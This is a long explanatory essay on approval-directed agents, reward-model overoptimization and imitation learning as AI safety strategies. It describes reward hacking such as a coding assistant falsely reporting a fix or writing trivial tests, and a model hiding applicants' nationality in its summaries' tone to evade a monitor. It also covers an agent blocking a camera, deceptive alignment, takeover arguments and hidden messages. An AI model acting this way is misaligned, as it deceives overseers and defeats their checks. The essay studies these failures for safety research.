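Turner makes a partial exception for approval-directed agents because they search over single actions, and there are far fewer actions than plans. An agent that takes twenty steps, with ten options at each, can follow any of 10²⁰ plans, but it compares only ten actions at a time. If the set of actions is small, Turner expects the problem of adversarial inputs to be "pretty tame."

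Even a set of four actions can include an adversarial one, as the failing program shows. A small set still helps because the overseer can rate every action himself instead of relying on the approval model's predictions.

If an action can be three paragraphs of English, Turner expects a smart agent to find and exploit seriously adversarial ones. Even with only ten sensible choices for each word, a 300-word text could take 10³⁰⁰ forms, so nobody could check more than a tiny fraction of them. An agent can also use text to flatter, mislead and persuade the reader, which it can hardly do with a chess move. A language model's responses are actions of this kind, so the exception does not cover the systems that developers train on approval today.

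### What an agent would lose without search

Christiano had similar worries but came to a different conclusion. In a later online discussion, he argued against giving up the method of picking the highest-scoring of many candidates, because systems that don't use it will not be competitive. His own plan for building stronger overseers also involves optimization, since it amplifies the optimization that individual people do. So developers have to fix the flaws in the rating even if they train the system by imitation.

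He hoped to do this by making the overseer more secure than the people it is built from. But he said this would remove only the weaknesses that came from the humans, not those that the learning process introduces. An approval model could still mispredict the ratings of an overseer that is hard to fool.

Another participant objected that a search is likely to be safer when the overseer runs it than when the training process does. An overseer who knows the situation can decide how many candidates to consider and avoid generating those likely to trigger a flaw. A training process applies the same precautions everywhere, and its designer has to choose them in advance.

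In reply to Turner's argument, Christiano wrote that planning toward a high score is a useful ingredient of powerful systems and that nobody has a safe algorithm to replace it. He said Turner's advice would be enough if planning turned out to be unnecessary or if everyone agreed to avoid it. He also accused Turner of conflating a grader out in the world, which an agent can manipulate by acting on it, with one inside the agent, which only compares plans. He thought fooling the second kind need not involve dangerous actions.

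Turner answered that he meant the grader inside the agent's head, and that he objected to the motive, not to planning. He also admitted he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks, since a value-child with bad values would still be deadly.

The computer engineer Wei Dai worried that an AI system that doesn't search for the best plan may be outcompeted by one that does. Turner thought that an exhaustive search would be the weaker strategy, because the agent would have to defend its own judgment against every misleading plan it generated. He said that he usually considers at most three plans himself. Wei Dai doubted that such a narrow search keeps people safe, because people who sincerely try to answer hard questions still talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies. He added that an AI system more capable than a person may have to search more.

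Wei Dai also compared the agent's grader to grant-makers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. These funders judge many proposals, some from applicants who will write whatever gets them funded. They try to make their evaluations harder to exploit rather than concluding that grant-making is hopeless. Turner replied that funders have no choice, because people who want their money already exist, but that someone designing a system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with applicants who care only about the funders' opinion.

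The comparison shows that a grader can be useful without being perfectly secure. But an applicant is rarely much more intelligent than the funder, and can't test a million drafts on an accurate copy of the funder's judgment before submitting one. An approval maximizer with a good model of its overseer can test many possible actions on that model before choosing one.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of a paper on one of the experiments described below, questioned whether value-child escapes the problem. Turner objected that grading sets two parts of a system against each other, because the agent tries to trick the grader and the grader tries not to be tricked. Shah answered that instilling values has the same structure. The human tries to make the agent's values match what people really want, while the agent looks for plans that score highly on the values it actually has. The agent will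 be drawn to any mismatch between its values and what people want, just as it would be drawn to an error in a grader.

Shah's answer implies that value-child, in Turner's example, is safer only if the mother can give him the right values more accurately than she can judge his plans. Turner points out that some people care about working hard, so such minds are possible, but he doesn't claim to know how to produce one reliably.

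### Fresh ratings for what the optimizer finds

Several experiments help show how far developers can secure a grader. The simplest safeguard is to have people rate the unusual actions that the optimizer finds. After some optimization, people compare the policy's new responses, the developer trains a new reward model on those comparisons, and optimization starts again. The new reward model's training data then includes actions that were off-distribution for the old one.

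Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model stood in for the human raters. It had 7 billion parameters, while the policy had 410 million and the proxy models had 70 or 160 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, then ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

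The reward models became more robust from round to round, and the policies' gold scores rose. But the gains shrank after three rounds for most versions of the method, and every version still showed a little overoptimization after four rounds.

The results depended heavily on what the developer kept between rounds. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest comparisons or a sample of them all. Restarting each round from the base policy was the robust choice, but it limited how far optimization could go. Policies that kept what they had learned in earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

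New ratings correct mispredictions, as with the false report. They don't help when an action fools the overseer or interferes with his rating, because the action gets a high rating in every round, which reinforces the model's prediction. Wolf and colleagues couldn't observe either problem because they treated the larger model's judgments as the truth.

### Scores from several models

A developer can also train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Suppose three models rate two of the coding assistant's actions as follows (again with invented numbers):

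| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Confidently report a fix it never made | 9.8 | 9.6 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 |

An agent that maximizes the average score makes the false report, while one that maximizes the lowest score fixes the bug. A milder form of pessimism is to maximize the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

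According to Bukharin and colleagues, earlier studies found that such ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. Their own measurements suggest one reason. Disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with quality, as measured by the gold score, among responses from a policy trained to find errors, but only −0.05 among ordinary responses. Disagreement is therefore a good warning sign for strange responses, but penalizing it everywhere mostly adds noise to the scores of ordinary ones.

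An ensemble protects only against prediction errors that its members don't all share, and models that learn from the same comparisons are likely to share some. An ensemble also doesn't protect against actions that fool the overseer, because every model that predicts his approval accurately will give those actions a high score.

### Training against an attacker

The attacking policy that Bukharin and colleagues trained finds a reward model's errors by looking for such disagreement. Its reward is

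R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from another reward model, and λ is a weight of 8 to 12. The attacker gets this reward only if R₁ is above the average for the base policy's responses. To do well, it has to write responses that one model likes and the other strongly dislikes.

They tested the attack on three leading reward models. Four people compared pairs of responses without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often the reward model preferred a response that the people considered worse, using 50 examples for each method:

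| Reward model | Ordinary policy, optimized past its best point | Policy trained to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 79% |

Each model had its own weakness. Skywork's gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest model favored responses without punctuation. Ordinary optimization had also found errors, but mostly less serious ones. The ordinary policy often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

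To repair a reward model, the researchers paired about 1,000 of the attacker's responses with better ones from the base policy, marked the attacker's as worse and retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the synthetic setting, their best performance rose only slightly, so the main benefit was more time before the policy went wrong. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

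This method applies Christiano's idea of finding flaws beforehand to mispredictions. As with his idea, the repaired model may still have flaws that the attack can't find. Bukharin and colleagues also note that their method misses a response if all the reward models wrongly score it as good. This includes responses that fool people, if the models have learned to predict those people's judgments.

### Optimizing one step at a time

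The measures so far try to improve the score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change what the agent optimizes instead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," and the method is close to Christiano's original proposal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards

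With MONA, it maximizes

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer. If an early step pays off for a reason the overseer doesn't see, training doesn't reinforce it.

MONA targets exploits that need at least two steps, where no single step is enough. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Another language model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all have the same answer, followed by programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same ratings but did not let the reward for the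 program influence how the model wrote tests. The resulting model earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In another experiment, a language model had to summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

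Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that almost never triggered the monitor but made better decisions than the financial information alone would allow. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the finances favorably for a Welsh applicant it should accept and with concern for an otherwise identical English applicant it should reject. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA showed no such effect, because its training did not reward summaries for helping the later decision in this way.

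The monitor probably didn't cause the model to hide nationality. When the researchers once rewarded mentions of nationality by mistake, the model still conveyed it only through tone, apparently because it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment used a small simulated grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes in for twice the reward. An agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box.

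### What MONA leaves open

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried rating each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The summaries soon began to encode the applicant's nationality again, because a summary that influenced the copy earned more approval. An overseer who relies on accurate forecasts can have the same problem. If traders in a prediction market noticed the hidden signal, they would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it worked.

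MONA helps most against adversarial actions that interfere with the rating process over several steps, such as blocking the camera. It also removes the reward for fooling an overseer through a series of steps that only work together. It doesn't make single actions any less dangerous, and the file that changes its own rating, the false report and the deceptive patch are all single actions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making a human rater expect good results. In the programming experiment, the model could still have cheated in its second step by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

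This protection also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved of it beforehand, so an agent trained with MONA probably wouldn't have learned it. Such an agent can still surpass an imitator, because the overseer may recognize a good action that he wouldn't have thought of.

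In their January 2025 study, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the day, which they considered too weak to need it. For stronger systems, they advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. This works for the same reason that Turner expects little trouble from a small set of actions, but steps become harder to keep small as a single response becomes able to do more. They also recommend combining MONA with methods that help people judge individual steps, as Christiano's AI helpers are meant to. To catch something like the deceptive patch, the developer still depends on someone finding the input that makes it fail.

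## What it means that an imitator does only what a human would do

MONA and the other safeguards are meant to limit what the approval maximizer can find, but it still searches for high scores. Premise 4 is that an imitator doesn't search for high scores at all. The strongest version of the case for imitation is that a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do," which *Against mimicry* presents as an unusually simple and robust way to exclude catastrophes.

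The same essay concludes that no one has such a guarantee, since a machine can usually only approximate what the human does. The next section covers how poor approximations go wrong, but even a very close approximation guarantees less than the slogan suggests.

### A catastrophe would be a bad imitation

Cohen and Hutter argue more narrowly that an advanced imitator would very probably not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever had such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would be imitating humans extremely poorly, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate them well. It is trained to be indistinguishable from humans, a goal they consider safe in itself. They contrast this with long-term planning reinforcement learning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather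 than as human-like as possible.

Ordinary training on demonstrations uses only the human's actions and the probability the imitator assigned to them. It doesn't evaluate the imitator's own actions, so it wouldn't detect a catastrophe caused by the imitator, even though an observer would certainly notice it.

### What the training loss punishes

For each demonstration, the usual loss is −ln p̂(a), where a is the action the human took. This is called log-loss, and its average is

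−Σ p(a) ln p̂(a) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) + KL(p‖p̂)

The first term on the right measures how unpredictable humans are, which training can't change. Reducing the loss therefore means reducing KL(p‖p̂), the divergence with the human distribution first. This divergence weights each action's term by how often humans take that action. If humans never take an action, giving it probability raises the loss only by leaving less probability for the actions they do take.

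The table shows the penalty for each of four errors the coding assistant from the earlier example could make. In each case, the probabilities of the other actions shrink or grow in proportion.

| The imitator's error | Cost per decision (nats) |
|---|---|
| Never reports a failure to fix the bug (humans: 4.9%) | infinite |
| Makes a partial fix 12.5% of the time (humans: 25%) | 0.058 |
| Takes an action no human ever takes 0.1% of the time | 0.0010 |
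| Makes a false report 0.2% of the time (humans: 0.1%) | 0.0003 |

The third figure is −ln(0.999). An imitator with this error takes about ten actions in every 10,000 that no human would take, yet its average loss is 0.752 nats, compared with 0.751 for a perfect imitator. A developer could hardly notice the difference, especially since nobody knows in advance how unpredictable humans are at a real task. Doubling the rate of false reports raises the loss even less. The loss also doesn't depend on how bad an action is, so putting 0.1% probability on a typing error raises it as much as putting 0.1% on deleting the user's files.

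The divergence in the other direction, KL(p̂‖p), is infinite in the third case, because the imitator sometimes does what a human never does. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that training reliably makes only KL(p‖p̂) small. A proposition in the paper shows that the human and another policy can both be within any small divergence ε of the imitator while that policy's divergence from the human is infinite.

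A policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the human, which matters once a developer starts optimizing. To prove this, suppose the human never takes some action, and the imitator takes it with probability ε/2 (for ε up to 1). The human's divergence from the imitator is then −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. If the new policy is identical to the imitator, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the human is infinite because it sometimes takes an action the human never takes.

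More careful learning doesn't remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues note that a good imitator in an unfamiliar situation has to assign some probability to actions the human would never take, because it doesn't have enough data to rule them out. If people took an action once in a thousand decisions, a set of 3,000 demonstrations would still contain no example of it 5% of the time, so its absence from the set gives the imitator little basis for treating it as impossible.

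Log-loss provides a weaker guarantee. If KL(p‖p̂) is ε, then at most a fraction ε of the imitator's actions are ones no human would take, averaged over situations like those in training. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes. But if a mistake must not happen even once in a billion decisions, ε would have to be about a billionth, and no feasible test could confirm that.

### Whether something inside the imitator could coordinate its errors

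Rare errors alone don't add up to a takeover. If a plan required ten particular non-human steps, each with an independent probability of 0.1%, the imitator would carry it out once in 10³⁰ attempts. Something would have to make the errors occur together. In most of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter reject, there is a candidate for this cause, usually a planning process inside the imitator that takes over its output.

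Two of the arguments come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. One is that an imitator of people who plan must contain a planner, which will find that controlling humans best serves its goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator only needs to reproduce human planning, which is a bit lazy and far from optimal. Computing a plan is also different from carrying it out. If the imitator works out what emails someone would send to get computers manufactured, no computers get made unless something sends those emails.

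Yudkowsky's other argument is that predicting well requires deciding what to think about. The part of the predictor that makes those decisions aims to predict accurately, and might seize resources to do so. But its choices have never visibly affected anything except the calculation it belongs to. Cohen and Hutter think it would therefore adopt the simpler view that its choices affect nothing else, and would have no reason to look for ways to influence the outside world.

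David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler description of people's actions than "achieve it as a human would," so an imitator might wrongly learn the simpler one. The reply is that no human has ever taken over the world to be sure of achieving a goal, so the simpler description doesn't fit the data. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator of human text continuing a story in which an AI system takes over. Cohen and Hutter respond that a human author can't write a takeover plan that would work, so a good imitation wouldn't contain one either.

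Christiano argues that a predictor might give serious weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and will insert well-timed errors to serve their own ends. Cohen and Hutter think the predictor would give more weight to the simpler hypothesis that leaves those beings out. They also report that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct.

The remaining argument adapts work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on "deceptive alignment." A planner with its own goal might imitate humans perfectly during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursue the goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that part of such a network must already compute what a human would do. The planner only approves that answer, so training would tend to replace it with something more useful. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on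 the network's design and becomes more complicated if the planner and the imitating part share components.

These replies make a takeover by a pure imitator look unlikely, although the reply about deceptive alignment leaves the most room for doubt.

### Taking the most probable action

If a developer has the imitator output its most probable response instead of sampling, the imitator maximizes a learned function, with p̂ in place of M, and the arguments about maximizers apply to it too.

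If the coding assistant had only four possible actions, this would improve it, because it would fix the bug every time. But a real assistant writes text, and it can write the same fix in many ways. Suppose 10,000 versions of the real fix are equally likely, and the other honest responses vary at least as much. Each version of the fix then has a probability of 0.007%. If the false report always has the same wording, its probability is 0.1%, about 14 times that of any other response. The imitator would make the false report every time, even if p̂ matched p exactly.

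A similar failure occurred in machine translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) examined a system that had learned from human translations to give each possible translation a probability. Such systems normally look for a probable translation using beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable beginnings, so it often misses the most probable translation overall.

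Stahlberg and Byrne found a way to search exhaustively. Each added word can only lower a translation's probability, so the program can discard any beginning that is already less probable than the best complete translation so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU, in the last column, measures overlap with a human translation.

| Search method | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation | BLEU |
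|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next word each time | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 beginnings | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exhaustive search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty one. For sentences longer than about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), this was nearly always the case. Beam search worked only because it usually failed to find the most probable translation. Wider beams found it more often and produced translations that were too short. With a stronger model, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8% of the sentences. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original, many were only slightly longer than that.

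### Why the most probable response can be empty

Stahlberg and Byrne treated the empty translations as errors in the model, but later work shows that they need not be. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and training data in which a small share of the examples are each replaced by one of ten bad outputs, chosen at random. The good abstracts divide their probability among so many possibilities that a bad output becomes the most probable one as soon as that share exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion is bad, a perfect imitator that samples produces a bad output once in a trillion tries, while one that always picks the most probable output produces a bad one every time.

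They also exhaustively searched the outputs of newer models. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA-7B, a general language model, and for 16% and 7.7% with two versions trained to follow instructions. Other top responses repeated part of the prompt. As the explanation predicts, top responses were better for prompts with a single factual answer than for open-ended ones. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, had already found that the empty output is almost never the most probable one when a model inflects a single word, a task that usually has very few correct answers.

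An imitator that samples has the opposite weakness. It reproduces people's common mistakes, whereas one that maximizes can turn a very rare mistake into its standard behavior. In another example by Yoshida and colleagues, every good story has 100 words, and noise misspells each word with probability 1/10. The most probable story contains no errors, but a sampled one has ten on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. (They give the probability of no errors as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is actually the chance that every word is misspelled.)

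*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers have mostly stopped searching for the most probable response in conversation and creative writing. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at each step, is still widely used, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026). Many systems also lower the "temperature," which shifts probability toward the more likely tokens.

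Both practices can expose errors that sampling mostly hides. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested open reasoning models on a high-school mathematics contest. All of them sometimes repeated the same text endlessly at low temperatures, and models trained to copy a larger model's reasoning did so far more often than the model they copied. One small imitator, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while its teacher hardly ever did. The paper's explanation is that small errors, correlated over time, grow into loops when there is too little randomness to break them up.

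### When a more probable response is better

Favoring probable responses often helps, just as moderate optimization of predicted approval does. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raise the probability of every whole response to a power and rescale. With a power of 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Sampling approximately from this sharpened distribution, without further training, nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science questions, and sometimes beat it.

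Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that the improvement comes from the sharpened distribution. They show that the approximate methods don't come close to that distribution and work more like a search for probable responses. To test the distribution itself, they trained models to match it much more closely. The table gives accuracy on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. In the simple search, the program periodically keeps the four most probable of 16 partial responses.

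| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | Phi-3.5-mini, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Approximate sharpening | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Simple search for probable responses | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Close match to the sharpened distribution | collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

The base model gained most from the approximate methods, but when training matched the target more closely, it collapsed into overly short responses. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, which favors short responses. The same bias produced empty translations in 2019. The instruction-tuned Qwen model did best with the closer match, perhaps because it had already learned how long an answer should be. One collapse in a small model doesn't establish a general rule, but it resembles overoptimization,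 with p̂ as the proxy score.

Premise 4 therefore holds for an imitator that samples from p̂. It becomes weaker as the developer moves from sampling toward choosing the most probable response.

### Imitation with a learned judge

Some imitators, such as those trained with Abbeel and Ng's method, search during training for actions that a learned classifier will label as human, even if they sample actions after training. Researchers call this adversarial imitation. It extends generative adversarial networks, which train one program to produce images that another can't distinguish from real ones.

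Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turned this into a general method for learning behavior. They wanted to avoid the compounding errors of training on single decisions, so their learner tries to match how often the expert encounters each combination of situation and action. It adjusts its policy π to reduce

max over c in C of (average of c under π − average of c under the expert)

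where c scores how unlike the expert a combination is, and C is the set of scoring functions available to the judge. If C contains every possible function, the difference reaches zero only when the learner matches the expert exactly. With a restricted C, the learner has to match only what those functions can measure. Ho and Ermon raise this as an objection to earlier methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, whose judges could use only weighted sums of features chosen beforehand.

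Unlike log-loss, this method evaluates the imitator's own actions, so it can penalize an action that no human would take. But it can't penalize anything the judge can't see. Suppose the judge reads the coding assistant's messages but never runs its programs. A false report then looks exactly like a report of a real fix. If fixing the bug is hard and writing the report is easy, training may well produce an assistant that makes false reports every time. An imitator trained with log-loss couldn't do that, because its loss would be infinite if it never produced the fixes that humans write.

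In an example from Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, humans always produce photos of cat drawings. The imitator does too, but its photos contain hidden messages that the judge can't detect. Training doesn't reward the messages, so there is no reason to expect them unless something else favors them. But training doesn't penalize them either, so the judge's inability to tell the imitator's photos from human ones is no evidence that the messages are absent.

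Arbital finds neither adversarial training nor log-probability scoring entirely satisfactory, but says log-probability scoring avoids this problem. That is nearly right, though the penalty shrinks as messages become rarer. If half of the imitator's pictures carried messages, it would have only half its probability left for the ordinary pictures that humans make, which would lower its score by 0.69 nats per picture. Messages in one picture out of a thousand would lower it by only 0.001 nats. Adversarial training, however, is better at revealing that an imitator is doing badly. If humans always solve Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, the judge can check the solutions, whereas a poor log-loss might only mean that the task is hard to predict.

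### A judge that stands still and one that keeps learning

Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested what happens when a language model searches against such a judge. They trained student models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, rather than people, using only its written responses. The judge learned to score GPT-5-Chat's response above the student's, and reinforcement learning trained the student to raise its own score.

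In one version, the researchers trained the judge first and then froze it. The student began to exploit it after about 300 training steps, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. In the other version, the judge kept learning from the student's latest responses, and Ye and colleagues saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps. The frozen judge was effectively a reward model, and the imitator found its errors much as an approval maximizer would. This is evidence against the idea that the goal of imitation is enough to prevent a search for errors.

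The method with the updated judge also worked better than plain imitation. In GPT-4o's evaluation, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 50.8 with this method and 49.2 after ordinary training on the teacher's responses. The teacher scored 51.7. The plain imitator scored lower even though its responses shared more short word sequences with the teacher's. The researchers chose which version of each model to report partly by whether its responses were an acceptable length, so we can't tell from the final scores whether length ever became a problem.

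A small simulation connects this to the two directions of KL divergence. The teacher's distribution over ten outputs had several peaks, but the student could form only one. When trained with log-loss, the student spread its probability over all ten outputs so that it missed none. It instead concentrated on a part of the distribution it could match when trained against a judge. Training against a judge therefore partly corrects the weakness of log-loss, but loses some of the teacher's variety.

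Updating the judge creates new problems. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) points out that a judge can perfectly distinguish the teacher's responses from the student's while giving all the student's responses nearly the same score. Noise then largely determines which responses training reinforces. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to make the scores more stable by keeping some comparisons as the student changes.

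### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

Christiano proposed a version of adversarial imitation in which the human helps. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a game in which the human, Hugh, and the imitator, Arthur, both attempt a task, and an AI system called Eva guesses which attempt is whose. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh must do the task but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur, so he looks for a way of doing it that Arthur can copy. If Eva guesses correctly, it gains a point and Arthur loses one. If it guesses wrongly, Eva loses a point and Arthur gains one.

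In the essay, Christiano assumes that Eva can tell success from failure, so Arthur can fool her only by succeeding at the task in a way that Hugh could too. Christiano calls what both can do the "intersection" of their abilities, and it can be smaller than either set of abilities. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving.

Once Arthur is trained, most of its actions go ahead without review. Occasionally the system pauses before acting, Hugh produces an action of his own without seeing Arthur's, and Eva has to say which action is Hugh's and which is Arthur's. Arthur chooses every action as if it were about to be tested this way.

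Christiano argues that the game is safe because only Hugh optimizes for effects in the world, when he decides how to do the task. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, it will attribute the action to Arthur, and Arthur does better by avoiding it. This argument covers only catastrophes that Eva recognizes. A patch that fails on inputs nobody tries would pass as Hugh's work, although Arthur would gain by writing one only if a sound patch were harder for it to produce.

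The protection therefore depends on Eva being roughly as capable as Arthur. Christiano notes that experiments with generative adversarial networks had already shown the need for this balance. Even a perceptive Eva would not be enough if Arthur could tamper with the game. Arthur is scored on the recorded guess, so he could win the round with a file that alters the record when Eva opens it, even if the file resembled nothing Hugh would do.

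## How imitators leave the range of human behavior

Log-loss limits an imitator's non-human actions only on average, and only in situations like those in the demonstrations. On a long task, the imitator may leave those situations, because each of its actions changes what it faces next. It may also lack some ability the human has, or learn something from the human's behavior that the human never meant to teach. Premise 5, that an imitator's actions stay human, can fail for any of these reasons.

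### How one slip leads to others

Suppose the coding assistant takes 1,000 small steps to rebuild a large program, and at step 200 it overwrites a file it still needs. No programmer in the demonstrations did this, so the assistant has no example of how to continue. Its next action is a guess, and a bad guess leads to a situation even less like the demonstrations, a problem researchers call compounding error.

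Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the cost can grow with the square of the number of steps. To see why, let T be the number of steps and ε the imitator's slip rate, which is the average chance per step that it departs from the human's choice in the states the human reaches. Assume the human always acts the same way in a given state and each step costs between 0 and 1.

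Until its first slip, the imitator is exactly where the human would be. The chance that the first slip comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the slip rate at that step. From then on, each step can cost at most 1 more than the human's would, and T − t + 1 steps remain, counting the slip itself. The expected extra cost is at most

Σ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ εₜ = T²ε

since the slip rates add up to Tε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to slip, and the other from the number of steps a slip can spoil.

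The table applies this to an imitator that slips once in a thousand decisions and never recovers.

| Steps | Chance of leaving the human's path | Average steps off course | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9,001 | 100,000 |

In a 1,000-step task, the imitator has a 63% chance of leaving the path and spends about 368 steps off it on average. If it returned immediately after every slip, it would average one step off the path.

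*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites examples in which mistakes do accumulate this way. In one, a system predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. The formula for this example gives 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps at the same slip rate, fewer than 368 because it allows a second slip to cancel the first.

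### Asking the human what to do next

In many tasks, mistakes are easier to correct. A driver who drifts toward the edge of the lane can steer back within seconds. Ross and colleagues prove that if one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the human takes over afterwards, the imitator's extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5, the imitator in the table would lose at most 5 steps out of 1,000.

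The proof compares two runs. The human takes over after step t in one and a step earlier in the other, so the runs differ only in who makes the decision at step t. The imitator gets that decision wrong with probability εₜ, and a mistake adds at most u to the total loss. Adding up the T comparisons gives the bound. But ε here is the error rate in the states the imitator reaches, and ordinary demonstrations include few of those states.

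Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer trains an imitator on demonstrations, runs it and records the states it reaches. The human then says what he would have done in each of those states. The developer adds the human's answers to the data, trains a new imitator on all the data so far and repeats the process. In early rounds the human can control some of the steps himself, because a poor imitator would otherwise spend much of its time in states that stop mattering once it improves.

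DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a human supplied the correct actions, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where a planning program supplied them. DAgger can't help much if even the human has no way to recover from a mistake. For example, once the assistant has overwritten the only copy of a file, u may be as large as the number of steps left in the task.

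Developers now train language models in a similar way through on-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher model guides a student model on responses the student has written. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to DAgger and notes that the teacher's reliability on the student's text is an open question. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that DAgger fits language-model agents poorly, because many actions can be judged right or wrong only much later and the teacher also makes mistakes.

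The teacher may still be able to recover from the states the student reaches. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026), researchers had the teacher take over late in the student's attempts, in the states where the two disagreed most. In every test environment, the teacher did better from those states than the student had. The paper concludes that compounding error only partly explains why this kind of training goes wrong.

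### When length does no harm

The quadratic bound is stated for a given slip rate. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a well-trained imitator's slip rate should shrink as tasks get longer, which can cancel the effect of length entirely.

If a human always acts the same way in a given state, and the imitator starts from the same point, the two pass through the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere during the task is therefore the same whether we measure it along the human's path or the imitator's, so a developer can estimate it from demonstrations alone.

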